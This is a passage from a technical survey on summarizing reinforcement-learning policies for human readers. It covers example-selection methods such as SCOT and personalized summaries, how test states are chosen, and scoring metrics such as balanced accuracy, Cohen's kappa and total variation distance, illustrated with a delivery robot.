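3. For each candidate trajectory, record which of the remaining constraints it imposes.
4. Add the trajectory that imposes the most constraints not yet covered, and repeat until none are left.

In the mud example, the robot also drives through a patch when the way around adds six steps. This shows that the penalty for mud is at most 6, which is redundant because the clip with a four-step detour already shows that it is at most 4. The only remaining constraints are that the penalty is at least 2 and at most 4, so SCOT would stop after the two clips that show them, or after one longer clip that includes both streets.

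Brown and Niekum use a grid of six cells, one of them gray, to illustrate how much a demonstration's starting point can matter. From one demonstration, the reader can infer that gray cells are no better than white ones, but not whether they are worse. From another, which starts in the top right corner and goes around the gray cell, the reader can learn as much about the rewards as from the entire policy.

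Finding the smallest possible set of trajectories is difficult, but the greedy version is guaranteed to cover at least 63% as many constraints as the best set of the same size. It also needs the agent's feature expectations only once, so it avoids solving a new inverse reinforcement learning problem for every candidate summary.

SCOT improves on Cakmak and Lopes's 2012 method, which picks demonstrations to shrink the volume of the set of reward weights still consistent with them. Volume is hard to estimate when there are many features, and it can also be misleading. If two routes are equally good and the summary shows the robot taking both, the weights must lie on a plane. A plane has no volume, so the older method stops, even though the reader may still be unable to tell most of the weights on that plane apart.

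Brown and Niekum prove that a reader who infers any reward in the policy's equivalence class can earn as much reward as the agent, as long as the inferred reward is not the same in every state. SCOT therefore aims for a small value difference rather than high accuracy. When two routes are equally good, a reader who predicts the one the agent doesn't take loses no reward, but the prediction is still wrong. The method also assumes that the agent behaves optimally for some weighted sum of known features. A robot that drives into puddles by mistake would produce misleading and perhaps contradictory constraints.

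SCOT normally determines how many trajectories to use. To compare summaries of equal size, Lage and colleagues stopped it when it reached the size limit and added random trajectories when it finished early. Some trajectories in a summary meant for reward inference may therefore have been chosen at random.

### Allowing for imperfect readers

Huang and colleagues wanted to choose examples for people, who can't tell a perfect route from one that is very slightly worse. The examples came from 21,216 simulated highway situations, which differed in the car's goal and in the position and speed of one other vehicle. The car either had to merge right or drive straight on. In most situations the other vehicle made no difference, but in three types it forced a choice:

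- when merging, to pull in ahead of the other vehicle or behind it
- behind a slower vehicle, to stay there or overtake
- in front of a tailgater, to change lanes or speed up

The method treats the reader as someone who starts with many possible reward weights $w$ and revises their probabilities after each example $\xi_i$:

$$P(w \mid \xi_1, \ldots, \xi_n) \propto P(w) \prod_{i=1}^{n} P(\xi_i \mid w).$$

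Let $d$ be the distance between the trajectory the person saw and the best trajectory under $w$, measured by reward, physical distance or maneuver. The readers with a cutoff set $P(\xi \mid w)$ to 1 if $d \leq \tau$ and 0 otherwise, while the gradual readers use $e^{-\lambda d}$. Exact inference is the special case of the cutoff rule in which $d$ measures reward and $\tau$ is zero.

At each step, the program adds the situation that most increases the probability of the car's true weights. It stops when no situation raises this probability, or after ten examples. Which examples are useful depends on the model of the reader. An exact reader can rule out weights because they would have put the car a few centimeters to the left, whereas a reader with a physical cutoff needs to see the car behave visibly differently. Huang and colleagues set $\tau$ and $\lambda$ so that the modeled reader would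 benefit from several different examples, and did not measure how forgiving people are.

They recruited 191 people online and kept the 161 who could name the car's two possible goals afterward. Each person watched the examples chosen for one type of reader. For each of six new situations, participants then picked which of four trajectories best matched the car's driving style and rated their confidence from 1 to 7. The rating was positive for a correct answer and negative for a wrong one.

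Showing more examples did not help, as the number of examples had almost no correlation with performance across the groups ($r = 0.03$). Most of the forgiving models did little better than exact inference, which showed people a single example. The best one, which used physical distance with a cutoff, beat exact inference ($p = 0.025$). This p-value overstates the evidence, because Huang and colleagues selected the best of five models and then tested it on the same data.

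The best model also did not clearly beat random selection. In a follow-up, 28 people saw eight examples from random situations, and the difference in scores was not significant ($p = 0.23$). The example chosen for exact inference appeared worse than random ones.

Huang and colleagues looked for the reason and found that people did well on maneuvers they had already seen. If people had seen the car merge ahead of another vehicle but never behind one, they tended to assume that it always merged ahead. When the car merged behind, they did worse than people who had seen no merging at all. A buyer whose only mud clip shows the robot going around the mud could make the same mistake. A second clip of the robot driving through mud corrects the impression, but if there is no room for one, it may be better to leave mud out.

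To quantify this, Huang and colleagues counted how many examples of the maneuver each person had seen. If a person had seen none, they used the negative of the number of examples of the opposite maneuver. This count correlated strongly with people's scores ($r = 0.83$). Because they devised the count after noticing the pattern in the same data, the correlation describes the study's results more than it tests the explanation.

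They then changed the objective to reward coverage:

$$P(w^* \mid \xi_1, \ldots, \xi_n) + \lambda_c \sum_{c} \mathbf{1}[\text{some example shows maneuver } c].$$

Here $w^*$ stands for the car's true weights. The coverage weight $\lambda_c$ stays at 0 while new examples still make the true weights noticeably more probable. After that it is 1, and the program adds the most informative example it can find for each maneuver not yet shown.

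With coverage added, the best model beat random examples ($p = 0.049$). Random examples that covered every maneuver did not significantly beat ordinary random ones ($p = 0.159$), so Huang and colleagues infer that modeling the reader also helps. But 0.049 is barely below the usual 0.05 threshold, and they did not correct it for the number of comparisons they made. A p-value just under the threshold for one method and one above it for the other also do not show that the two methods differ. The harm from one-sided examples is the more useful finding because it gives anyone choosing a summary something specific to check.

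Huang and colleagues had to sort the situations into maneuvers before they could cover them. Altmann, Davignon and colleagues (2025), in *Surrogate Fitness Metrics for Interpretable Reinforcement Learning*, search for varied behavior without a list of maneuvers. Their method, REACT, starts the agent from ten positions and records what it does. It then alters and recombines the positions over 40 rounds, each time keeping those that lead to the most distinctive trajectories. A trajectory scores highly if it runs far from the others, and if it differs from them in how much ground it covers or in how certain the agent is of its actions.

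REACT finds some behavior that would never appear in ordinary footage. In a simple grid, an agent trained from one starting position stood still when started from certain others, which random starts did not always reveal. REACT also scored about 0.75 on a measure that Altmann and colleagues call fidelity, compared with 0.35 for random starts. But this measures how much the total reward varies between demonstrations, not whether anyone can predict the agent from them. For a fully trained robot arm, which behaved much the same from every starting position, REACT did no better than random starts. REACT is a promising way to avoid one-sided summaries, but someone still needs to test it with readers.

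### Fitting the summary to one person

Choosing good examples can require knowing the learner in some detail. *An Overview of Machine Teaching* (Zhu, Singla and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of teaching a program the line $y = 2x$. One point on the line, such as (1, 2), is enough if the program uses ordinary least squares. A program that also penalizes steep slopes, with a penalty weight of 1, would learn a slope of 1 from the same point. To teach it the right line, the teacher would have to show it the false point (1, 4). A vendor can't make the equivalent correction, because every clip must show what the robot really does. The overview also describes a method that doesn't require false examples, in which the teacher asks the learner for a prediction and uses the answer to work out how they learn.

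*PPS* (Qian, Huang and Unhelkar, 2024) applies a similar idea to policy summaries. Its method, Personalized Policy Summarization, starts with a list of candidate policies that a person might believe the agent follows, including the real one. It gives each candidate an equal starting probability, which represents the person's estimated belief in it. It then alternates between quizzes and examples.

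A quiz consists of a few questions about what the robot will do in a given state. The method assumes that the person picks one candidate policy according to their beliefs and answers the entire quiz from it. It therefore asks about states where the answer will best reveal which candidate that is. If the answers point to candidate $z$, the belief in each candidate $\pi_i$ changes. With the settings that Qian and colleagues chose, their formula simplifies to

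$$b(\pi_i) \leftarrow \tfrac{1}{3}\big(2\,b(\pi_i) + \mathbf{1}[i = z]\big).$$

The new estimate is a weighted average, with two-thirds of the weight on the old estimate and one-third on the quiz result. With 24 candidates, if three quizzes all indicate the same candidate, its probability rises from 0.04 to 0.36, 0.57 and then 0.72.

The method next picks the example that should most increase the person's belief in the real policy. It allows for the possibility that the person misunderstands the example and learns nothing. If $p_c$ is the probability that they understand it, the expected belief after they see the robot take action $a$ in state $s$ is

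$$b(\pi_i \mid s, a) = p_c \, \frac{\pi_i(a \mid s)\, b(\pi_i)}{\sum_j \pi_j(a \mid s)\, b(\pi_j)} + (1 - p_c)\, b(\pi_i).$$

The method sets $p_c$ to 0.5 at first and later to the share of quiz questions the person has answered correctly.

Suppose a buyer assigns probability 0.7 to "the robot always avoids mud", 0.2 to the true policy, "it avoids mud only if the detour is short", and 0.1 to "it ignores mud". A clip in which the robot drives through mud to avoid a long detour rules out the first possibility. With $p_c = 0.5$, it raises the buyer's belief in the true policy from 0.2 to 0.43. A clip in which the robot takes a short detour around mud rules out only the third possibility and raises that belief to 0.21. This buyer should see the clip of the robot driving through mud first. If the 0.7 and 0.1 were swapped, the buyer should see the short detour first.

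Qian and colleagues tested the method on a robot that docks at the nearest odd-numbered door and on one that carries out up to four rescue tasks in a fixed order. After about three quizzes, the method estimated simulated users' beliefs acceptably well. When the robot's policy changed, these users learned the new policy faster from personalized examples. However, they revised their beliefs by the same formula that the method used to choose examples, so the method had an accurate model of them from the start.

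The method was less accurate with real people. In an online study, 33 participants read a short description of what the robot was trying to do and then took three quizzes. The method identified the policy they had read about for 12 of them in the rescue task but only 2 in the navigation task. The descriptions were part of the problem, since people who had read them answered only about half of the 12 navigation questions correctly. For another 7 people in the rescue task and 12 in the navigation task, the method picked a policy that agrees with the right one in about 96% of states. This mistake has little effect on reconstruction accuracy, because someone who believed the wrong policy would still predict most actions correctly.

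The main trial involved 30 students, half of whom received personalized examples. Everyone first learned one policy and was then told that a software update might have changed the robot's behavior. They saw six examples of the new policy, with quizzes in between. Both groups took the quizzes, so any difference between them should come from the choice of examples. Finally, the students predicted individual actions and ranked the robot's objectives by priority.

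| Task | Objectives score, general examples | Objectives score, personalized examples |
|---|---|---|
| Navigation | 70.77% | 86.15% |
| Rescue | 76.92% | 88.46% |

The personalized group also did better on the questions about actions, which are closer to policy reconstruction, but Qian and colleagues describe only the improvement in the table as significant. With 15 students per group, the trial was too small to show how much personalization helps people predict a robot's actions. The method also requires someone to list the candidate policies in advance. A buyer who believes something not on the list, perhaps that the robot follows a remote operator's instructions, will get examples that correct a different misconception.

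Choudhury, Miura and Zilberstein remove the need for a list in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning Approach for Policy Summarization*, a short paper in the 2025 workshop volume *ToM4AI 2025*. Their program represents the person's belief by a sample of possible rewards $\tilde{R}_1, \ldots, \tilde{R}_n$, drawn from a continuous range. It scores an action by how much more likely it is under the true reward $R^*$ than the person expects:

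$$\frac{P(a \mid s, R^*)}{\frac{1}{n}\sum_i P(a \mid s, \tilde{R}_i)}.$$

An action with a true probability of 0.9 scores 3 if the person assigns it 0.3, but only 1 if they already assign it 0.9. The program plans a whole demonstration to maximize the total score, including the value of reaching states where the person has more to learn. One risk of using a ratio is that an unlikely action can also score highly if the person considers it even less likely. In a small grid with three goals, the chosen demonstrations helped a simulated reader infer the rewards more accurately. Choudhury and colleagues have not yet compared the method with other ways of teaching or tested it on people.

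### Summary size and random comparisons

Researchers set the size of a summary in two ways. Brown and Niekum fix how well the reader must do and look for the smallest set of examples that reaches that level. Lage and colleagues instead fix the size and look for the best summary within that limit, which makes methods easier to compare.

Lage and colleagues tried summaries of 12, 24, 36, 48 and 60 states. For HIV and Pac-Man, they chose the smallest size beyond which the best settings for each method stopped changing, which was 24 for HIV and 12 for Pac-Man. In the grid, they could apply this rule only to the reward-inferring reader, and it gave 24. When they later showed the HIV summaries to people, they cut the size to 12 so that everything would fit on one page. Altmann and colleagues chose ten demonstrations, partly because larger collections kept more demonstrations that were not very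 distinctive.

None of these sizes is right in general. Comparing methods at one size can be misleading, because almost any method does well with a large enough summary and few do well with two examples. Plotting accuracy against $k$ is more informative. If a reader learns as much from 12 chosen states as from 40 random ones, the method saves the reader from studying 28 states.

That calculation requires random summaries, which are the natural standard for judging whether a selection method is worth using. They should have the same number of states as the chosen summary and the same trajectory length, since trajectory length also affects accuracy. How the random states are drawn matters too, because sampling from the robot's ordinary day gives mostly uneventful sidewalks, while sampling from all possible states gives many situations the robot rarely meets.

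A single random summary may be unusually good or bad. Huang and colleagues dealt with this by generating 1,000 random sequences, ranking them by how informative they were and using the middle one. They generously gave the random group eight examples, the most any other group had seen. But they ranked the sequences with the exact reader, which had done equally well with every sequence in the simulations, so its ranking may be a poor guide to which sequence is typical for a person. A simpler solution is to draw ten or more random summaries and assign each participant one of them.

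### Scoring a summary with the reader that chose it

When the same program chooses the summary and takes the test, a high score partly results from the design. Huang and colleagues acknowledge this about their own simulations, which confirm that the search works but don't show whether the modeled reader resembles a person. The simulated users in the personalization study have the same limitation.

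Suppose the vendor picks six clips for an imitation reader and reports that this reader predicts 89% of the robot's actions. A competitor picks six clips for a reader that infers rewards and reports 91%. The two figures can't be compared, because each vendor used a different reader and chose clips to suit it. A fairer test would give both sets of clips to both readers, as Lage and colleagues did with their summaries, and preferably to a third reader that neither vendor had used. The same readers should also be given random clips. If the chosen clips beat random ones only with the reader they were chosen for, a buyer has little reason to expect them to help.

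The choice of states can cause a similar problem. The greedy method for the imitation reader picks examples by counting errors in the states outside the summary, which may be the same states later used for the test. This does no harm in a grid of 81 tiles, because the test covers every remaining state and the score is the reader's actual accuracy. A delivery robot has far too many states to test them all, so the vendor would have to use a sample. If the vendor picks clips that minimize errors in that sample, the reader will tend to be more accurate there than on other streets. The vendor should choose the clips using one sample of streets and measure accuracy on another.

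## Choosing the situations to test on

Even with separate samples of streets for choosing clips and for testing, the vendor has to decide which streets to test on. This choice can greatly change the score for the same buyer and the same six clips.

Suppose the robot has only three actions: it drives on when the sidewalk is clear, waits at busy crossings and turns aside for mud. None of the clips shows mud. The buyer predicts correctly in 95% of the clear-sidewalk states, 80% of the crossing states and 30% of the mud states. The robot spends 90% of its time on clear sidewalks, 7% at crossings and 3% near mud. But mud can lie in so many places that 60% of all possible states involve it, while 25% involve clear sidewalks and 15% involve crossings.

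The table compares the buyer's accuracy for five choices of test states with the accuracy of someone who has watched nothing and always answers "drives on".

| Test states | Question the score answers | Buyer | Always "drives on" |
|---|---|---|---|
| All unseen states, counted equally | How much of the policy can the buyer reconstruct? | 0.54 | 0.25 |
| Weighted by how often the robot meets them | How often will the buyer be right on an ordinary day? | 0.92 | 0.90 |
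| Important states only (crossings) | Is the buyer right when the decision matters most? | 0.80 | 0 |
| Balanced across the three actions | Can the buyer tell when the robot takes each action? | 0.68 | 0.33 |
| Unlike any state in the summary (mud) | Can the buyer predict beyond what the clips show? | 0.30 | 0 |

A buyer who wants few surprises in daily use needs the accuracy weighted by how often each situation occurs. But an accuracy of 0.92 is weak evidence that the clips helped, because someone who never saw them scores 0.90.

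It is common to count all states equally, as *Interpret Policies in Deep Reinforcement Learning using SILVER with RL-Guided Labeling* (2025) does when it measures the fidelity of a stand-in policy. But the source of the states matters as much as the formula. Common situations turn up more often in recordings, so counting recorded states equally weights situations by their frequency. The HIV accuracies from Lage and colleagues, for example, come from simulated treatment, so they mainly reflect the conditions that the agent's patients pass through.

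Amir and colleagues suggested measuring accuracy on subsets such as important or common states. Importance is usually calculated from the agent's Q-values, which causes two problems. HIGHLIGHTS uses the same formula to choose the examples in its summaries, so a test on important states favors them. Also, an agent that doesn't recognize a danger may give all its actions similar Q-values there, and the test would then leave out a state where a wrong prediction could be harmful.

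Balancing the test situations across actions stops people from scoring well by giving the same answer every time. Situations can also be balanced by whether the agent acts correctly. In *Evaluating Explainable AI*, Hase and Bansal included equal numbers of correct and incorrect model outputs, so that people could not succeed by working out the right answer and assuming the model would give it. For the robot, half the questions would come from streets where it makes a mistake.

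Huang and colleagues balanced their highway test by asking one question about each of the six maneuvers, such as merging ahead of the other vehicle or behind it. This revealed the harm from one-sided examples, whereas a test made up only of merges ahead would have favored them. But the scores don't measure how well people would predict the car on an ordinary stretch of highway, where there is usually little to predict.

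### The nine HIV states

Lage and colleagues' study with human participants shows how much the choice of states can matter. Each participant predicted the agent's action in nine states. The researchers also ran their two programs on those nine states, so the programs' accuracy there can be compared directly with their accuracy on the larger set.

| HIV summary chosen for | Reader | Unseen states from simulated runs | Nine test states |
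|---|---|---|---|
| imitation | imitation | 0.89 | 0.67 |
| imitation | reward inference | 0.44 | 0.33 |
| reward inference | imitation | 0.76 | 0.33 |
| reward inference | reward inference | 0.91 | 0.78 |

With the summary chosen for reward inference, the imitation reader's accuracy fell from 0.76 to 0.33, or three correct answers out of nine. Chance is unlikely to explain the drop. A reader that is right on 76% of a large set of states would get three or fewer right in a random sample of nine less than 1% of the time.

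They had instead picked the states to meet two conditions. Each reader had to do better with its matched summary than with the other one, as it did on the full set, and the agent's actions had to be spread about evenly across the four treatments, since nine states can't be divided equally among them. Either condition could have lowered the score. States where a reader does equally well with either summary don't help preserve the matched summary's lead, and a reader that relies on the agent's most common treatment loses its advantage when all treatments are about equally common.

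This was a sensible choice because Lage and colleagues wanted to know whether people do better with a summary that suits the way they generalize. A state that everyone predicts correctly from either summary doesn't help answer that question, and with only nine questions per person there was little room for such states. If people generalized like one of the programs, the selection made a difference between the summaries easier to detect.

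But it also made the difference larger. For the imitation reader, the advantage of the matched summary grew from 0.13 on the full set to 0.33 on the nine states. In the grid, the selection raised the scores of both matched pairs, from 0.63 to 0.78 and from 0.91 to 1.00, so it did not simply produce a harder test. The nine-state figures therefore don't estimate general accuracy or how much matching usually helps. But they are the right figures to compare with the scores of people who answered the same nine questions. A person who got four right did better than the imitation reader with the summary chosen for reward inference, even though that reader scored 0.76 on the full set.

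### Grading difficulty in advance

Lee and colleagues developed a way to estimate how hard a question is before anyone answers it. It assumes that people predict the robot's route by inferring its rewards. Let $B$ be the set of reward weights that a person might believe in, and let $C(\xi)$ be the set of weights for which the robot's actual route $\xi$ is the best one. Then

$$\text{difficulty}(\xi) = \frac{1}{\text{size of } B \cap C(\xi)}.$$

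A question is hard if few of the rewards that the person considers possible would lead to the right answer.

Suppose a buyer knows that the robot loses 1 point for each step and thinks it could lose anywhere from 0 to 10 points for driving through mud. The true penalty for mud is 3. On a street where the way around the mud adds two steps, the robot goes around. Any penalty above 2 predicts this, which is 80% of the buyer's range, so the question is easy. Where the way around adds four steps, the robot drives through, and only penalties below 4, or 40% of the range, predict that. A street with one patch of each kind is harder still, because only penalties between 2 and 4, or 20% of the range, predict the whole route.

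A buyer who has seen the two mud clips described earlier will find all three questions easy, because those clips already narrow the cost to between 2 and 4. A question's difficulty therefore depends on what the person has learned. To grade difficulty the same way for everyone, Lee and colleagues assumed that after the demonstrations people would know only whether each feature was good or bad for the robot, not how good or bad.

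The researchers sorted the possible questions in three simulated worlds by overlap, grouped them into five clusters and used the first, third and fifth as three levels of difficulty. They recruited 216 people, each of whom predicted 18 routes, six at each level. After four people were excluded for unusually poor results, the rest predicted the robot's route correctly 86% of the time on easy questions, 71% on medium ones and 40% on hard ones. They were also less confident on harder questions (a rank correlation of −0.36). Skipping the second and fourth clusters made the levels more distinct, so the grading might not separate more similar questions as well.

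The same study compared two ways of choosing demonstrations. One used the standard algorithm's alternatives, and the other, the counterfactual-based method, used the alternatives that a person was likely to have in mind. The counterfactual-based demonstrations lowered accuracy on easy questions from 0.90 to 0.83 and raised it on hard ones from 0.37 to 0.44. The overall effect was not significant ($p = 0.49$).

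A different mix of questions could have made one kind of summary score higher overall. With only easy and hard questions, the counterfactual-based summaries would have been about four points behind if 80% of the questions were easy, and four points ahead if 80% were hard. An average over all questions would have hidden this pattern, though the gain on hard questions is only just significant ($p = 0.048$) and needs confirmation.

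Lee, Simmons and Admoni (2024) suggested in a follow-up study, *Closed-loop Teaching via Demonstrations to Improve Policy Transparency*, that the earlier lessons had moved too quickly past the basics. They added quizzes during teaching, with feedback and extra demonstrations for people who made mistakes. The final test again had two easy, two medium and two hard questions per world. Among 204 people, the average reward lost through wrong predictions was 0.24 with the full method and 0.42 with demonstrations alone. Most of the difference came from the harder of the two worlds, so a study that used only the easier one might have missed it.

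### Rare behavior

A random sample of states can easily miss an exception to the agent's usual rule. If the exception occurs in a share $q$ of states, the probability that $n$ random questions include it at least once is

$$1 - (1-q)^n.$$

Suppose the robot follows its usual rule in all but 1 state in 1,000. Nine random questions will include an exception 0.9% of the time. For a 95% chance of including one, the vendor needs about 3,000 questions. A program can answer that many in a moment, but if people answer nine each, the vendor needs more than 330 people, all with different questions. Even then, a reader who had learned the usual rule perfectly but knew nothing about the exception would score about 0.999.

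An exception to an agent's usual behavior may be the most important thing to know about it. *Interactive Explanations for Reinforcement-Learning Agents* (2025) describes a simulated car that drives normally until it is in a particular lane and position relative to another car. It then switches to a second policy that tries to hit other cars. The study asked people to find what triggered the switch. Someone who had learned only the normal policy could predict nearly all of the car's driving but not its attempts to hit other cars.

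Searching for exceptions is better than waiting for a random sample to include one. The vendor can run the robot in a simulator, compare its actions with a simple rule that fits most of them, and collect the states where the two disagree. Half the test questions could then come from these states, with accuracy on them reported separately. If the vendor also wants an overall figure, it has to weight each group of states by its real frequency.

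This only works if the simulator or the recordings contain the exception. *Textual Explanations and Their Evaluations for Reinforcement Learning Policy* (2026), which turns written explanations into rules for choosing actions, describes a related gap in which some states fall under no rule, either because the method removed infrequent cases or because those states never appeared in the recorded data. If the test lets a reader skip such states, an explanation that covers very little can look highly accurate. Hase and Bansal avoided this by making people predict the model's output for every input.

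### Ties and near-duplicates

When several actions are equally good, even a reader who knows exactly what the agent wants can pick a different one from the agent. Lage and colleagues left such states out of the grid questions they gave to people. Lee and colleagues kept them and accepted any optimal route.

Both solutions are fair to a reader who infers rewards, but they don't test how the agent breaks ties. If the delivery robot always passes a lamppost on the left, a buyer could learn this from the clips, and it may matter to a pedestrian standing there. A test of what this particular robot does should include the lamppost and count only "left" as correct. When the agent breaks ties at random, no reader can predict the result, so it makes more sense to leave those states out or accept every action the agent might take.

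Test states that nearly duplicate states in the summary cause the opposite problem, because they are too easy to predict. If two video frames are a tenth of a second apart, anyone who has seen the robot brake in the first will predict braking in the second. If the vendor splits its footage at random, many test states may come moments before or after a clip in the summary. Testing on streets left out of the summary entirely avoids this.

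Hase and Bansal's results suggest that an explanation can help more with close variations than with new cases. They tested explanations that compared an input with the most similar of a set of known examples. On new inputs, people's accuracy fell by 2.6 percentage points, which was not significant. On edited versions of the explained inputs, it rose by 9.5 points ($p = 0.032$). But the tests also differed in that only the second let people see the explanation while predicting. Each estimate has a margin of error of about nine points, so the size of the difference is uncertain.

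Researchers disagree about how far test cases should be from the examples. In *ALMANACS*, a benchmark for explanations of language models, Mills, Su and colleagues (2023) argue that the two should differ clearly, because within a familiar range of cases a reader can predict well by interpolating between known answers, without understanding the model. They built questions from templates with five blanks and held back some of the possible phrases, so the test contained both new combinations and phrases absent from the examples. On average, none of the explanation methods they tried helped a language model predict better than it did from the examples alone.

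Mayne and colleagues warn that test cases can also be too different from the explained case. In an example they take from earlier work, a model's explanation compares the weights of a hummingbird and a pea and concludes that the hummingbird is heavier. The test question is whether a pea weighs the same as a dollar bill. The explanation doesn't cover dollar bills, so the reader has to guess what weight the model would assign to one. Mayne and colleagues therefore choose real cases that differ from the explained one in only a few features.

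The two positions are compatible if the test reports accuracy at several distances. For the robot, the vendor could count how many features differ between each test street and the street in the nearest clip. It could also record how often copying the action in that clip gives the right answer. If copying does as well as the buyer, the test has not shown that the buyer learned anything more general.

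### Tests under changed conditions

The most distant test states come from conditions that the agent does not normally meet. Witty, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *Measuring and Characterizing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, divide an agent's possible states into three groups:

- on-policy states, which the agent meets when it follows its own policy
- off-policy states, which it could reach but normally doesn't
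- unreachable states, which are valid but which no sequence of actions leads to from the usual starting point

An experimenter can produce off-policy states by making the agent take several random actions, or by letting a person or another agent play for a while before handing over control. Producing unreachable states requires changing the simulator. *Explore-Go* (2024) makes a similar distinction between reachable and unreachable states when it examines how well agents handle new situations.

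Witty and colleagues trained agents to play Amidar, a video game in which the player scores by tracing the lines of a grid. When they started a game with one line already filled in, which left the agent no further from completing the level, it earned about a tenth of its usual reward. After some changes to the game, the agent mostly stood still. A reader who had inferred from ordinary play that the agent wanted points would have expected it to keep tracing lines. The agent also overestimated the reward it would earn from unfamiliar states, which is another reason to be careful about using its Q-values to pick important states. The study covers one type of agent in one game, and agents that began their training games with random moves coped better.

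Frost, Watkins and colleagues (2022), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Policies through Counterfactual Trajectories*, tested whether people could predict an agent's behavior under changed conditions. The agent had learned to reach a goal in a simulated four-room building, always starting in the same room. It usually failed when it started in a certain other room. People watched ten videos of the agent, then chose which of three possible continuations it would follow from that other room.

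One group saw random videos and another saw critical states, and in both the agent started in the usual room. For the third group, a separate program first walked the agent to a wide range of places in the building, and the videos showed what the agent did from there. Frost and colleagues call these counterfactual trajectories. Each group had ten people, who all answered ten questions.

| Videos | Correct choices |
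|---|---|
| Random | 4% |
| Critical states | 15% |
| Counterfactual trajectories | 36% |
| Guessing | 33% |

The first two groups did far worse than guessing. None of their videos showed the agent in the room used for the test, and one of the wrong answers always showed it reaching the goal. Frost and colleagues noticed that many participants assumed that an agent that does well in one situation does well everywhere, which would explain the result. The counterfactual trajectories seem to have prevented this mistake, but they did little to help people identify what the agent did. In a second task, people predicted only whether the agent would succeed. Accuracy was between 63% and 69% in all three groups, with no significant differences.

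Frost and colleagues also expect their method to help with changes that barely affect how the agent perceives its surroundings, such as a missing piece of wall. It should also help if moves have unusual effects in only a few places, because people could still predict what the agent does afterward. They don't expect it to help if moves work differently everywhere, or if the agent starts somewhere it could never have reached before. Their experiment tested only a new, reachable starting point.

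A score on one kind of change therefore doesn't reliably predict the score on another. *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) classifies tests by what changed, such as the starting states, and by whether the agent keeps learning. In policy reconstruction, the agent should not keep learning, because its policy would change while the reader was trying to predict it. *Diagnosis, Feedback, Adaptation* (2023), which involves people in adapting agents to new conditions, samples its test tasks separately for each kind of change. The robot's vendor could similarly report separate scores for snow, darkness and roadworks, because an average could hide that buyers can't predict what the robot does in snow.

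## Scoring the reconstruction

After choosing the test states, the vendor has to score each reader's answers. Counting the correct answers is the simplest method, but it can rank readers in the wrong order.

Suppose two readers predict what the delivery robot does in the same 100 states. The robot goes forward in 90 of them and brakes in 10. Reader A always predicts "forward". Reader B correctly predicts all 10 brakes and 75 of the 90 forwards, but wrongly predicts "brake" in the other 15.

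| Criterion | Reader A | Reader B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 90% | 85% |
| Balanced accuracy | 50% | 92% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0 | 0.5 |

Reader A is more accurate, but B has learned more about the robot. A gives the same answer everywhere, so its answers carry no information about when the robot brakes. The robot always goes forward when B predicts "forward", and it brakes 40% of the time when B predicts "brake", compared with 10% overall.

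### Correcting for a common action

One remedy is to give some states more weight than others:

$$\text{accuracy}_w = \frac{\sum_{s \in H} w(s)\,\mathbf{1}[\hat{\pi}(s) = \pi^*(s)]}{\sum_{s \in H} w(s)}.$$

Plain accuracy gives every state a weight of 1. The weights can also reflect how often the robot meets a state or how much depends on its decision there. B outscores A once a braking state counts for more than 1.5 forward states. If it counts for 10 forward states, A scores 47% and B scores 92%. Whoever sets the weights can therefore decide which reader scores higher, so the vendor should fix them before seeing any answers.

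Balanced accuracy is the average of the reader's accuracies for each action. If $H_a$ is the set of test states in which the agent takes action $a$, and there are $m$ actions, then

$$\text{balanced accuracy} = \frac{1}{m} \sum_a \frac{1}{|H_a|} \sum_{s \in H_a} \mathbf{1}[\hat{\pi}(s) = a].$$

A gets 100% of the forwards and none of the brakes right, which averages 50%. B gets 83% of the forwards and 100% of the brakes right, which averages 92%. Any reader who always predicts the same action scores $1/m$, however common that action is.

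However, a few rare states can dominate balanced accuracy. In the example, a wrong answer about a braking state lowers the score by five points, while one about a forward state lowers it by about half a point. Balanced accuracy can also understate the importance of false alarms. B scores 92% even though 15 of B's 25 "brake" predictions are wrong. The F1 score for braking accounts for these errors. It is the harmonic mean of the share of brakes that the reader predicts (100% for B) and the share of the reader's "brake" predictions that are right (40%). B gets 0.57, and A, who never predicts a brake, gets 0.

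Cohen's kappa compares the accuracy with the agreement that would arise by chance if the reader gave each answer equally often but without regard to the state:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}, \qquad p_e = \sum_a p^*(a)\,\hat{p}(a).$$

Here $p_o$ is the accuracy, $p^*(a)$ is the share of test states in which the agent takes action $a$, and $\hat{p}(a)$ is the share in which the reader predicts it. B predicts "forward" 75% of the time, so $p_e = 0.9 \times 0.75 + 0.1 \times 0.25 = 0.70$ and $\kappa = (0.85 - 0.70)/0.30 = 0.5$. For A, accuracy and chance agreement are both 0.9, so $\kappa = 0$.

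Kappa depends on the mix of test states as well as on the reader. If the robot braked in half the states and B remained just as accurate for each action, B's kappa would rise from 0.5 to 0.83. Kappas from different test sets are therefore not comparable. Kappa also gives no credit for knowing which action is common, even though a buyer who had expected the robot to stop every few meters would find it useful to learn that it mostly keeps going.

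### When more than one answer is right

Suppose that in 6 of the 15 states where B wrongly predicts a brake, the robot is early for its delivery and would lose nothing by stopping. A scorer who wants to know whether B understands the robot's goals might accept either answer there. B's accuracy then rises to 91%, just above A's 90%. In general, the reader gets credit for any action whose Q-value is within a small tolerance $\epsilon$ of the best:

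$$\text{credit}(s) = \mathbf{1}\big[Q(s, \hat{\pi}(s)) \geq \max_a Q(s,a) - \epsilon\big].$$

A tolerance is necessary because a trained agent's estimates are rarely exactly equal, even for equally good actions. But the tolerance can be too large. On the empty sidewalk where keeping left is worth 8 and keeping right is worth 7.9, a tolerance of 0.05 accepts only "left", while 0.2 accepts both. The Q-values should also be the agent's own. If they came from a better robot, a buyer who correctly predicted that the agent would drive into a puddle could lose the point.

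*On the Performance of Maximum Likelihood Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2012) scores a reconstruction by the share of states in which its best action matches the expert's, and notes that some states have more than one optimal action. It argues that whether a learner should match the best policy or the expert's actual mix of paths depends on the task. When scoring summaries, giving credit for any equally good action hides the agent's habits, such as always passing a lamppost on the left.

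A policy that chooses at random needs a different score. Suppose the robot waits 70% of the time at a certain crossing and goes 30% of the time. A reader who always predicts "wait" will be right 70% of the time, the highest accuracy possible. A reader who knows the exact probabilities and answers "wait" 70% of the time will be right only 58% of the time ($0.7^2 + 0.3^2$), so the better-informed reader gets a lower accuracy score.

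The solution is to ask for probabilities and measure how far they are from the agent's. Total variation distance is half the sum of the differences:

$$\text{TV}(s) = \tfrac{1}{2} \sum_a \big|\pi^*(a \mid s) - \hat{\pi}(a \mid s)\big|.$$

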